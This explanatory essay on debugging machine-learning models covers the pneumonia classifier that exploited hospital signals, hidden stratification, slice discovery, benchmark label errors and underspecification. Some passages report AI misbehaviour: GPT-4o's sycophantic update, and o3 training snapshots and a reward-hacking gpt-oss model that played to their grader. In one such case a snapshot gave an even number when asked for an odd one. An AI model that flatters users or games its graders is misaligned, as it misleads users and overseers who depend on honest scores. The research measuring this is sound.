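# Why high accuracy is not enough: finding errors in models and data, and tracing behaviour to training examples

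## What an accuracy figure measures and what it leaves out

Model debugging means finding where a machine-learning model fails and what in the model or its data causes the failure. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, which is easy to compute and to compare across models. But a model with high accuracy can still be wrong about most patients of a certain kind, or get its right answers by relying on something irrelevant to the question.

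### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, each training example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give. For example, a chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image network with 6,963,081 parameters, which is small by present standards.

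Training adjusts the parameters so as to shrink the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the loss on that example is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p nears zero. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and each slope shows how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. A training step moves every parameter slightly downhill:

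θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss over a batch of examples, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size. The procedure doesn't specify which part of an X-ray the model should use, so the model can learn to use anything in the image that lowers the loss.

Few models start from random parameters. Most are first pretrained, which means trained at length on a large general collection of data, and then fine-tuned, which means trained more briefly on data for a specific task. Zech and colleagues fine-tuned a network on X-rays after it had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A language model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing.

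A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training examples, so developers measure it on a test set kept out of training. Zech and colleagues assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to a tuning set for choices such as when to stop training, and 20% to the test set. They split by patient because a network can score well by memorising a person whose X-rays appear in both the training and test sets. *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0*, a 2018 checklist from the Stanford DAWN research project, lists this leak between sets among the common ways to overestimate a model's performance.

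Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of test cases. The term also covers benchmark scores for language models. Accuracy misleads when one answer is rare. At one of the hospitals in Zech's study, 1.2% of the X-rays had the pneumonia label, so a program that always answered "no" would be 98.8% accurate there. Medical researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC fixes this problem, but it is still a single number for the whole test set.

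### A group inside the average

Suppose a model gets 97% of 10,000 test cases right, which leaves 300 errors. On 200 of those cases, perhaps all the X-rays from one old scanner, it is right only half the time. These cases make up 2% of the test set but account for 100 errors, a third of the total. The model makes the other 200 errors on the remaining 9,800 cases, so its accuracy there is about 98%.

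The model's accuracy on the group has little effect on the overall figure. If the model got all 200 wrong, overall accuracy would drop only to 96%. If a repair raised accuracy on the group from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, less than the sampling error on a test of this size (about 0.3 points either way).

Such groups turn up in real evaluations. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, 2025) sorted patients by how likely they were to have the disease, given their clinical context before the X-ray. Models tended to do worse on the patients with higher probabilities, the ones a hospital would worry about most.

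An accuracy figure does not show which inputs fail together, whether the data contain errors, why a particular input got its output, or which training examples produced the model's behaviour.

People will notice the scanner group only if they think to sort the errors by scanner or have a tool that suggests it. Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so if 2% of the test labels were wrong, a flawless model would score 98%. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show an X-ray that labelling software had marked as pneumonia although the radiologist's report said nothing suggested it. The software had matched the word and missed the negation. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of such labels, they disagreed with a substantial share. The question about a single input matters to a doctor with one patient and one prediction,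 for whom an average over thousands of other people is little help. Anyone who wants to repair a model also needs to know which examples to change.

### Where bugs arise

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts bugs by the stage of supervised learning at which they enter, to test which explanation methods catch which kind. Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the loss L(X, Y; θ) on training inputs X and labels Y. Prediction then computes f(x; θ) for a new input x. A bug can be in the training data X and Y, the parameters θ, or the new input x.

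Faults in the training data include wrong labels and spurious features, which are parts of the input that correlate with the right answer in the data but don't determine it. If every bird in the training photos appears against blue sky, a model can learn to label pictures of blue sky "bird". Faults in the model include weights that a coding error has reset to their starting values and layers frozen by mistake, so that training never adjusted them. Faults at test time involve the new input, which may be of a kind absent from the training data, or which the software may have resized or rescaled differently from the training images.

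A held-out test detects some of these faults much better than others. Reset weights sharply lower the score at once. A frozen layer may lower it by only a few points, which nobody will notice without knowing what the score should have been. A misleading cue such as blue skies is harder to detect because a test set from the same collection contains the same cue, so the fault raises the score. A mismatch in preprocessing may begin only after the test. Adebayo and colleagues note that their scheme covers only standard supervised learning, and that bugs with several simultaneous causes may not fit it neatly.

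### The pneumonia classifier and the hospitals

Stanford DAWN's checklist repeats what it calls an urban legend about a military classifier that was meant to tell allied tanks from enemy ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Zech and colleagues documented the same fault in a neural network trained on chest X-rays. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained the neural network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together and kept the Indiana images as an outside test.

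The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from the two training hospitals combined. Measured separately for each hospital, its AUC on those same patients was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and NIH supplied 80% of the cases without pneumonia. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn pneumonia case above a randomly drawn case without pneumonia. In about 73% of such pairs, the first case comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so a rule based only on the hospital ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both cases come from the same hospital and the rule does no better than chance. The rule's expected AUC is therefore 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which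 ignores the image, and measured 0.861.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. An experiment with the training data gives better evidence that it did. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

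| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, new patients at the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the held-out score and the lower the score in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores have wide margins of error (0.552 to 0.730 for the score of 0.641), but the pattern holds in both directions.

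Zech's network probably learned to recognise both the hospital and the disease. It reached an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai, which it could not have done by telling hospitals apart. Later accounts tend to simplify this result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites a classifier that learned to recognise the hospital rather than the disease. The network may also have learned to use differences between departments within Mount Sinai. Another network separated the hospital's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without an error, and the two departments had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%. The researchers discovered only by looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different makers, and that one maker's scanners stored images with light and dark reversed.

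A network's internal activations can still show which hospital a chest X-ray came from. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on these activations, to separate NIH images from Stanford ones. The probe was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra training to suppress the hospital signal lowered the probe's accuracy to 85.0% but did not reliably improve pneumonia detection on outside data.

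How much performance a model loses at a new hospital is less settled. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on NIH images and saw its average AUC fall from 0.921 on held-out NIH images to 0.516 on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a similar network on the same two collections and saw a fall only from 0.857 to 0.824. Rafferty and Rajan scored the CheXpert images against labels that software had extracted from reports, while Chapagai and colleagues used the consensus of several radiologists. Part of the larger fall may therefore come from errors in the extracted labels rather than in the model, although the studies also differ in their choice of findings and images.

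Even the milder result leaves out a serious fault. A network outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it flags a case. With cut-offs tuned at NIH, the network of Chapagai and colleagues flagged 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford cases well.

### Habits that no test scores

In all these cases the model gives wrong answers somewhere, and a suitable test could count them. A language model may have faults even when none of its answers are wrong. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on example responses and then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This training affects how the model writes as well as what it answers, but a benchmark of mathematics or coding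 questions doesn't measure how it writes.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no score to weigh against the good results. It released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI suspects that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes goblin metaphors that likewise came to attention through complaints from users and staff rather than a falling score.

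A model can also score well for a reason that will not hold outside the test. Højmark and colleagues took successive snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the model's grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. The copies' behaviour tended to differ more in later snapshots, and on two honesty tests the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on which account it had been trained on. A high honesty score from such a model is weak evidence of how it would behave without a grader.

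Researchers disagree about what to add to the accuracy figure. Some think it is enough to test more groups, more hospitals and more kinds of behaviour, because the faults will then show up in the measurements. Others want to inspect the computation inside the model, because two models can compute the same answers in different ways and then give different answers on the next input. Researchers in training data attribution try to trace an output to the training examples with the largest estimated effect on it, hoping to fix the fault at its source. Others think people should read, check and search the data directly before they estimate anything.

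## The view that better measurement is enough

Zech and colleagues found the fault in the pneumonia network by scoring it separately for each hospital and varying its training data. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o because the company had no test for sycophancy. Some researchers and philosophers conclude from failures like these that developers need better tests. They think developers do not need to understand how a model reaches its answers if they measure those answers well enough.

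### The case from medicine

The best-developed argument for this view comes from the philosophy of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and after more than fifty years of use nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors can justify these prescriptions with evidence that patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatment by chance, can provide that evidence without any theory of how the treatment works.

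Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this was false. A similar theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which harmed patients and used up scarce resources. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, although their developers had reason to expect each one to work. On this argument, an account of how a network reads an X-ray deserves the same caution as a theory of how a drug works. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two models because it is harder to explain will miss diagnoses it could have made.

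One much-discussed case seems to count against this view. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

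Defenders of measurement answer that the prediction was correct for patients under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. They want hospitals to validate a model for one specific use and discourage all others. This is a good answer, but it requires more than a held-out test. Every patient in the held-out records had also received the usual care, so the model would have passed. Only a trial of the new way of allocating beds, or a person who noticed the odd rule about asthma, would have revealed the danger.

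Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also argue that explanations of a model need justification. Suppose a network A classifies moles, and a second program P describes how A works, perhaps with a heat map over the image or a decision tree. A doctor who trusts A because of P needs a reason to think that P describes A correctly. But the doctor cannot follow P either, and P may leave out a variable that affects A's output. A third program to check P would raise the same question.

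Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the position that a doctor may believe a result because a process that is right most of the time produced it. They take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of how somebody built the model;
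- the record of earlier successes and failures with such systems;
- the judgement of experts.

The regress argument works well against a separate program that explains a network after the fact, but less well against a model simple enough for a doctor to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, which is a weaker position than the title of their article suggests.

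They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors can accept the prediction and defend their decision on grounds of safety.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretable models as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or protection from discrimination, and that there may be a more direct way to get it. For instance, an auditor who suspects that a lending model disadvantages women can compare its decisions on men and women with similar finances. An essay in ACM Queue (2018) helps Krishnan's case by arguing that few authors state precisely what interpretability means or how their proposed technique is useful.

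Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it keeps a model from working in new settings or keeps doctors from making good decisions with it. Critics of the measurement view emphasize the second problem, arguing that a prediction helps a patient only through the doctor who interprets it, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand might do more good. Hospitals could settle this with a trial comparing doctors who use each model. Whether a model will work in new settings is harder to settle. Nobody can test it in every setting where people will use it, so much depends on how good the available tests are.

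### Accuracy by group

The simplest way to improve on a single accuracy figure is to report a separate figure for each group of cases. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes these separate figures as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States. However, somebody has to know which groups to report.

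Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the problem its usual name, hidden stratification. One label covers several distinct kinds of case, and nobody has recorded which kind each case is. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. The researchers tried three ways of finding the kinds on which a model does badly.

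In the first, which they call schema completion, an expert decides in advance which kinds of case matter and labels the test set accordingly. A radiologist did this for a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The network's sensitivity, the share of real fractures it caught, was 98.1% overall but 91.1% on cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% on subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the network missed about four, so the true sensitivity on such fractures could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

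The second way is error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, compared with a reported 0.87 overall. The patients without drains had not yet been treated and were the ones who most needed a diagnosis.

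The third way uses an algorithm to group the test images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal activations for each image and sorted them with k-means, a method that divides points into k clusters around k centres. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% of the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed on limb X-rays. The network did markedly worse on degenerative joint disease (an AUC of 0.76, against 0.91 overall), but these cases made up similar shares of the two clusters (12% and 8%).

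Groups also overlap, which makes a gap between them hard to interpret. If women of one ethnicity more often have dense breast tissue, a lower score for that ethnicity may come from the density. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* adjusted for such overlaps in a study of mammograms. Neither race nor tissue density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a miss after the researchers adjusted for density, race and age, so a table of accuracy by race alone would have misled the developers.

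### Tests of behaviour

Developers can also write test cases for a particular ability, much as programmers write tests for a function. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed this for language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a tool with three types of test. They tried the tests on commercial systems that rate the sentiment of a text as positive, neutral or negative.

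A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. To test negation, the researchers used a template to generate sentences such as "I can't say I recommend the food", which should be rated negative. One commercial system failed 76.4% of these cases. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing Chicago with Dallas in a tweet thanking an airline. The same system changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, the answer should either move in a given direction or stay the same. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make the rating more positive. The system failed 34.6% of tests of this type.

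Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers with each other, so they need no labels and are easy to run on large amounts of real text. The failure rates are for software from 2020, but the method applies to any model that takes text.

A developer may prefer to test a suspicion on real examples instead of invented ones. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who sees a toxicity filter reject a few harmless comments about Muslims and wants to know whether it does so generally. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, turns the criterion "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question with a few worked examples, asks a language model that question about every comment in the dataset, and collects the comments that get a yes. The developer can then measure the filter's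 accuracy on that slice, meaning a group of inputs that share a describable property.

Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on a platform for sharing evaluations and found that nearly all the slices in them used existing annotations or simple properties such as text length. They also judged that 32 of the 41 abilities Ribeiro and colleagues had tested would be hard to pick out with a simple program. Developers had apparently been measuring the slices that were easy to compute. Language models now make it practical to measure many other slices, but their labelling errors make the resulting figures less reliable, and a person still has to propose the criterion for each slice.

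### Searching for slices that nobody has named

Slice discovery tries to remove that last requirement. It begins with a definition of a bad slice. Let S be 1 for inputs inside the slice and 0 for inputs outside it, and let m be a measure of performance such as accuracy. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, count a model as underperforming on the slice if

E[m | S = 1] < E[m | S = 0] − ε

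where E[m | S = 1] is the average performance inside the slice and ε is a margin that the user chooses. In their experiments with trained models, ε was 10 percentage points of accuracy. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare the slice with the whole population instead of with the remainder, and use loss, so that higher is worse:

E[loss | S = 1] > E[loss] + ε

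The two conditions are nearly equivalent for a small slice but differ more as the slice grows. Suppose a model is right on 50% of cases in a slice and 98% elsewhere. Its accuracy on the slice is always 48 points lower than on the remainder. Compared with its accuracy on the whole population, the gap is 47 points if the slice holds 2% of the data, but only 24 if it holds half.

These two conditions are not enough, since the set of all inputs that the model got wrong meets both perfectly but gives a developer no useful information. The slice must also be coherent, meaning its members share something a person would recognise. Domino looks for such slices in three steps.

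First, Domino embeds the inputs, which means it represents each one as a list of numbers, with similar inputs getting similar lists. It takes these embeddings from a separate model, such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to give an image and text that describes it similar embeddings.

Second, it fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group j has its own share of the data, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings with a centre and a spread, a mix of true labels, and a mix of predictions by the model under test. For example i, write zᵢ for the embedding, yᵢ for the label and ŷᵢ for the prediction. Domino searches for the groups that make the following quantity as large as possible:

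Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The search alternates between estimating the probability that each example belongs to each group and using those probabilities to re-estimate each group's centre, spread and mixes. Because it uses labels and predictions as well as embeddings, the method favours groups whose members look alike and are misclassified in the same way, such as X-rays showing a chest drain and a healthy lung that the network has classified as collapsed. When the exponent γ is zero, only appearance counts. A high value groups examples with the same kind of error even if they look less alike.

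Third, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves roughly what sets these examples apart from others of their class. It then compares this difference with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest.

To test how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known bad slice. Some slices were rare subclasses, some had many wrong labels, and in some a spurious feature was correlated with the right answer, as the hospital was with pneumonia. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of problems, depending on the type of slice.

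On photographs with a spurious feature, Domino's mixture model did worse than a simple rule that sorts examples by true label and predicted label, so Domino is not a general remedy for shortcuts. It also missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, so finding no problems in a model would be little evidence that the model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

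Yu and colleagues build coherence directly into the search. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and give it a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights are chosen by an optimiser to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much coherence counts. A cap on the sum of the weights limits the size of the slice. The first term rewards examples that the model gets badly wrong, and the second rewards choosing examples that are neighbours. On the benchmark from the Domino study, an average of 47% of the top ten examples belonged to the true slice when there was a spurious feature, compared with 36% for Domino. For rare subclasses the figures were 61% and 53%.

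These benchmarks contain planted slices. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Domino that needs no labels, using real chest X-rays and skin photographs. In the X-rays, it consistently found groups on which the classifier's accuracy was below 60%, while accuracy on most groups was around 90%. Sorting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, produced no group with accuracy that low. The groups Domino found did not match divisions by sex, age or ethnicity, which supports the claim in *Beyond Metadata* (2026) that clinically relevant failures don't always follow the information available to developers.

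The classifier's 5% accuracy on the most striking group of skin photographs exaggerates what the search discovered. The group held 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have called at least about 680 benign lesions malignant. The method had sorted images partly by the classifier's predictions, with a high γ of 50. In a collection where nearly every lesion is benign, a group formed around the prediction "malignant" will have low accuracy almost automatically. The result is still more than an artefact, because Bissoto and colleagues found that the groups shared visible traits such as colour and size.

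Embeddings can also omit the cause of an error. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages deep networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task, such as small differences in how a scanner acquires an image. If those differences cause errors but are not represented in the embeddings, clustering the embeddings will not find the errors.

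### Slices that look bad by chance

The more slices a developer examines, the more will look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 3% everywhere and a developer checks 1,000 slices of 50 cases each. A slice will contain 1.5 errors on average, but has about a 1.7% chance of containing five or more, which is an apparent error rate of at least 10%. The developer can therefore expect about 17 alarming slices even though the model has no weak spot, and an inventive person could think of an explanation for many of them.

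The developer could set a stricter threshold, but to keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 1,000 slices below 5%, they would have to ignore any slice with fewer than nine errors. A slice with a true error rate of 10% would reach nine errors only about 6% of the time, so the developer would miss nearly all such slices.

It works better for the developer to find suspicious slices with one set of cases and measure them with a second. With 200 new cases per slice, a true error rate of 3% gives six errors on average and a rate of 10% gives 20, so the two are easy to tell apart. Bissoto and colleagues did this, fitting their groups on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another. The obstacle is usually a shortage of cases, as with the 38 subtle hip fractures.

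### Errors in the test

All these methods assume that the test labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this assumption for ten widely used test sets. They flagged suspicious labels with a method called confident learning and had people review them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the ImageNet validation set for a decade, and at least 6% of its labels were wrong.

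Label errors at this rate matter little when measuring a weak model, but they can outnumber a strong model's own mistakes. If a model is right on 99% of cases and 3% of the labels are wrong, it will appear to be wrong on about 4% of cases, and in three-quarters of those the label will be wrong, not the model. Label errors can also change how models rank. Northcutt and colleagues found that on ImageNet with corrected labels, a small network, ResNet-18, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled examples rose by just 6%. The larger networks seemed better at reproducing the labelling mistakes.

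Benchmarks for language models have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real programming problems and runs software tests on its solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, and the 138 made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit shows flaws in at least 16% of the whole set. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores, while the faulty tests lower them.

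Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Neither percentage is a share of models' answers or a measure of how far off any model's score was.

A test can also be too easy because of how the data was split. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, reports that accuracy usually exceeds 95% in papers that choose test images at random, and lies between 60% and 90% in papers that keep training and test patients separate. The papers cover different tasks, so leakage between training and test sets may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer relying on measurement has to check the split and the labels before interpreting accuracy on any subset of the data.

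### Equal scores, different models

Even with a correct and well-designed test, a developer may not know which of several models they have. If every bird in a collection appears against blue sky, a classifier that recognises birds and one that recognises blue sky could get the same held-out score, even though they would classify a photograph of an empty blue sky differently.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost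 everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. Take β = 0.3 and D = 10, then β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But under the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic, and under the second less than 5%. More data from the early weeks would do little to help anyone choose between them.

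D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained copies of a network on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The copies had almost identical accuracy on held-out images but differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. Nobody had chosen between these behaviours, and there was no reason to prefer one copy to another based on held-out accuracy.

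This is the main objection to relying on measurement, because it applies even when the sample is large and the labels are correct. Defenders answer that the stress tests did reveal the difference. If a clinic may buy a new camera, the model's developers should test on images from several cameras and keep the copy that does well on all of them. D'Amour and colleagues likewise recommend thorough testing on tasks specific to the application. This works for conditions that developers can anticipate and reproduce. For other conditions, they need some other reason to trust one of two equally accurate models over the other.

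### Models that respond to the grader

Being tested can itself change how a language model behaves. Højmark and colleagues, whose work on o3 snapshots was discussed earlier, study reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a late training snapshot for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. A strongly reward-seeking model could score as well on an honesty test as a model that is honest in general.

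Højmark and colleagues designed a measurement to tell such models apart. A simple version would teach a model that its grader likes a certain style of code and then see whether the model adopts the style. But it might do so because it concludes that users like the style too, or merely because the training documents mentioned it often. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. One of the two fine-tuned copies learns that the grader prefers feature f and the authority prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

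grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the authority prefers f)

For the coding tests, f might be the list comprehension, a compact way of building a list in Python, and its opposite the for-loop. If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that sides with the authority would have a negative gap. The grader gap rose during the o3 run, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small and fairly flat. This suggests that the model was becoming more responsive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

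Nobody knows how reward-seeking a real model is, so the researchers also tried the measure on models whose tendencies they partly knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Its gap on the comprehension test was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less deeply, had a much smaller gap. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

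The honesty tests used the same design. In one, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without that tool. A single score would show how often the model keeps its promise, but the paired copies also show how much that rate depends on what the model believes about its grader.

Defenders of measurement can claim this as a success. Højmark and colleagues counted what the models wrote and did, and distinguished early snapshots from late ones without examining internal activations. But their test needs permission to fine-tune the model, which an outside auditor may not have. It also changes the model before measuring it, and covers only the preferences the researchers wrote into the documents. They had reason to suspect the grader because training snapshots of several leading models had reasoned in writing about what the grader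 would reward. Højmark and colleagues consider such reasoning a poor basis for measurement, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

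## The view that the model's computation must be inspected

A test can show that a model mistakes huskies for wolves without showing why. The cause might be the dog's ears, its pale eyes or the snow under its feet, and each would need a different fix. Researchers who want to inspect the model's computation argue that understanding a wrong output requires knowing what the model used to produce it. The argument applies to correct outputs too, because a model that recognises wolves by the snow around them will be right about most wolves.

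Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining it piece by piece does not provide that understanding. Debugging usually aims only to find the cause of a particular error.

### What decided the output

Suppose a program gives each photograph a "wolf" score:

score = 0.5 × fur + 3 × snow − 2

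Each feature is 1 if the photograph shows it and 0 if not, and the program outputs "wolf" when the score is above zero. A husky in the snow scores +1.5. The same dog without the snow scores −1.5, which changes the output. Snow alone scores +1, so the program would also output "wolf" for an empty snowfield. The background decides the output, but the program would still make no mistakes on a test set where every wolf stands in snow and every dog on grass.

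Anyone can read the weights of this program. A neural network has no single weight for snow, so researchers use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x, and xᵢ for one feature of that input, such as a pixel. The simplest attribution is the input gradient,

∂f/∂xᵢ

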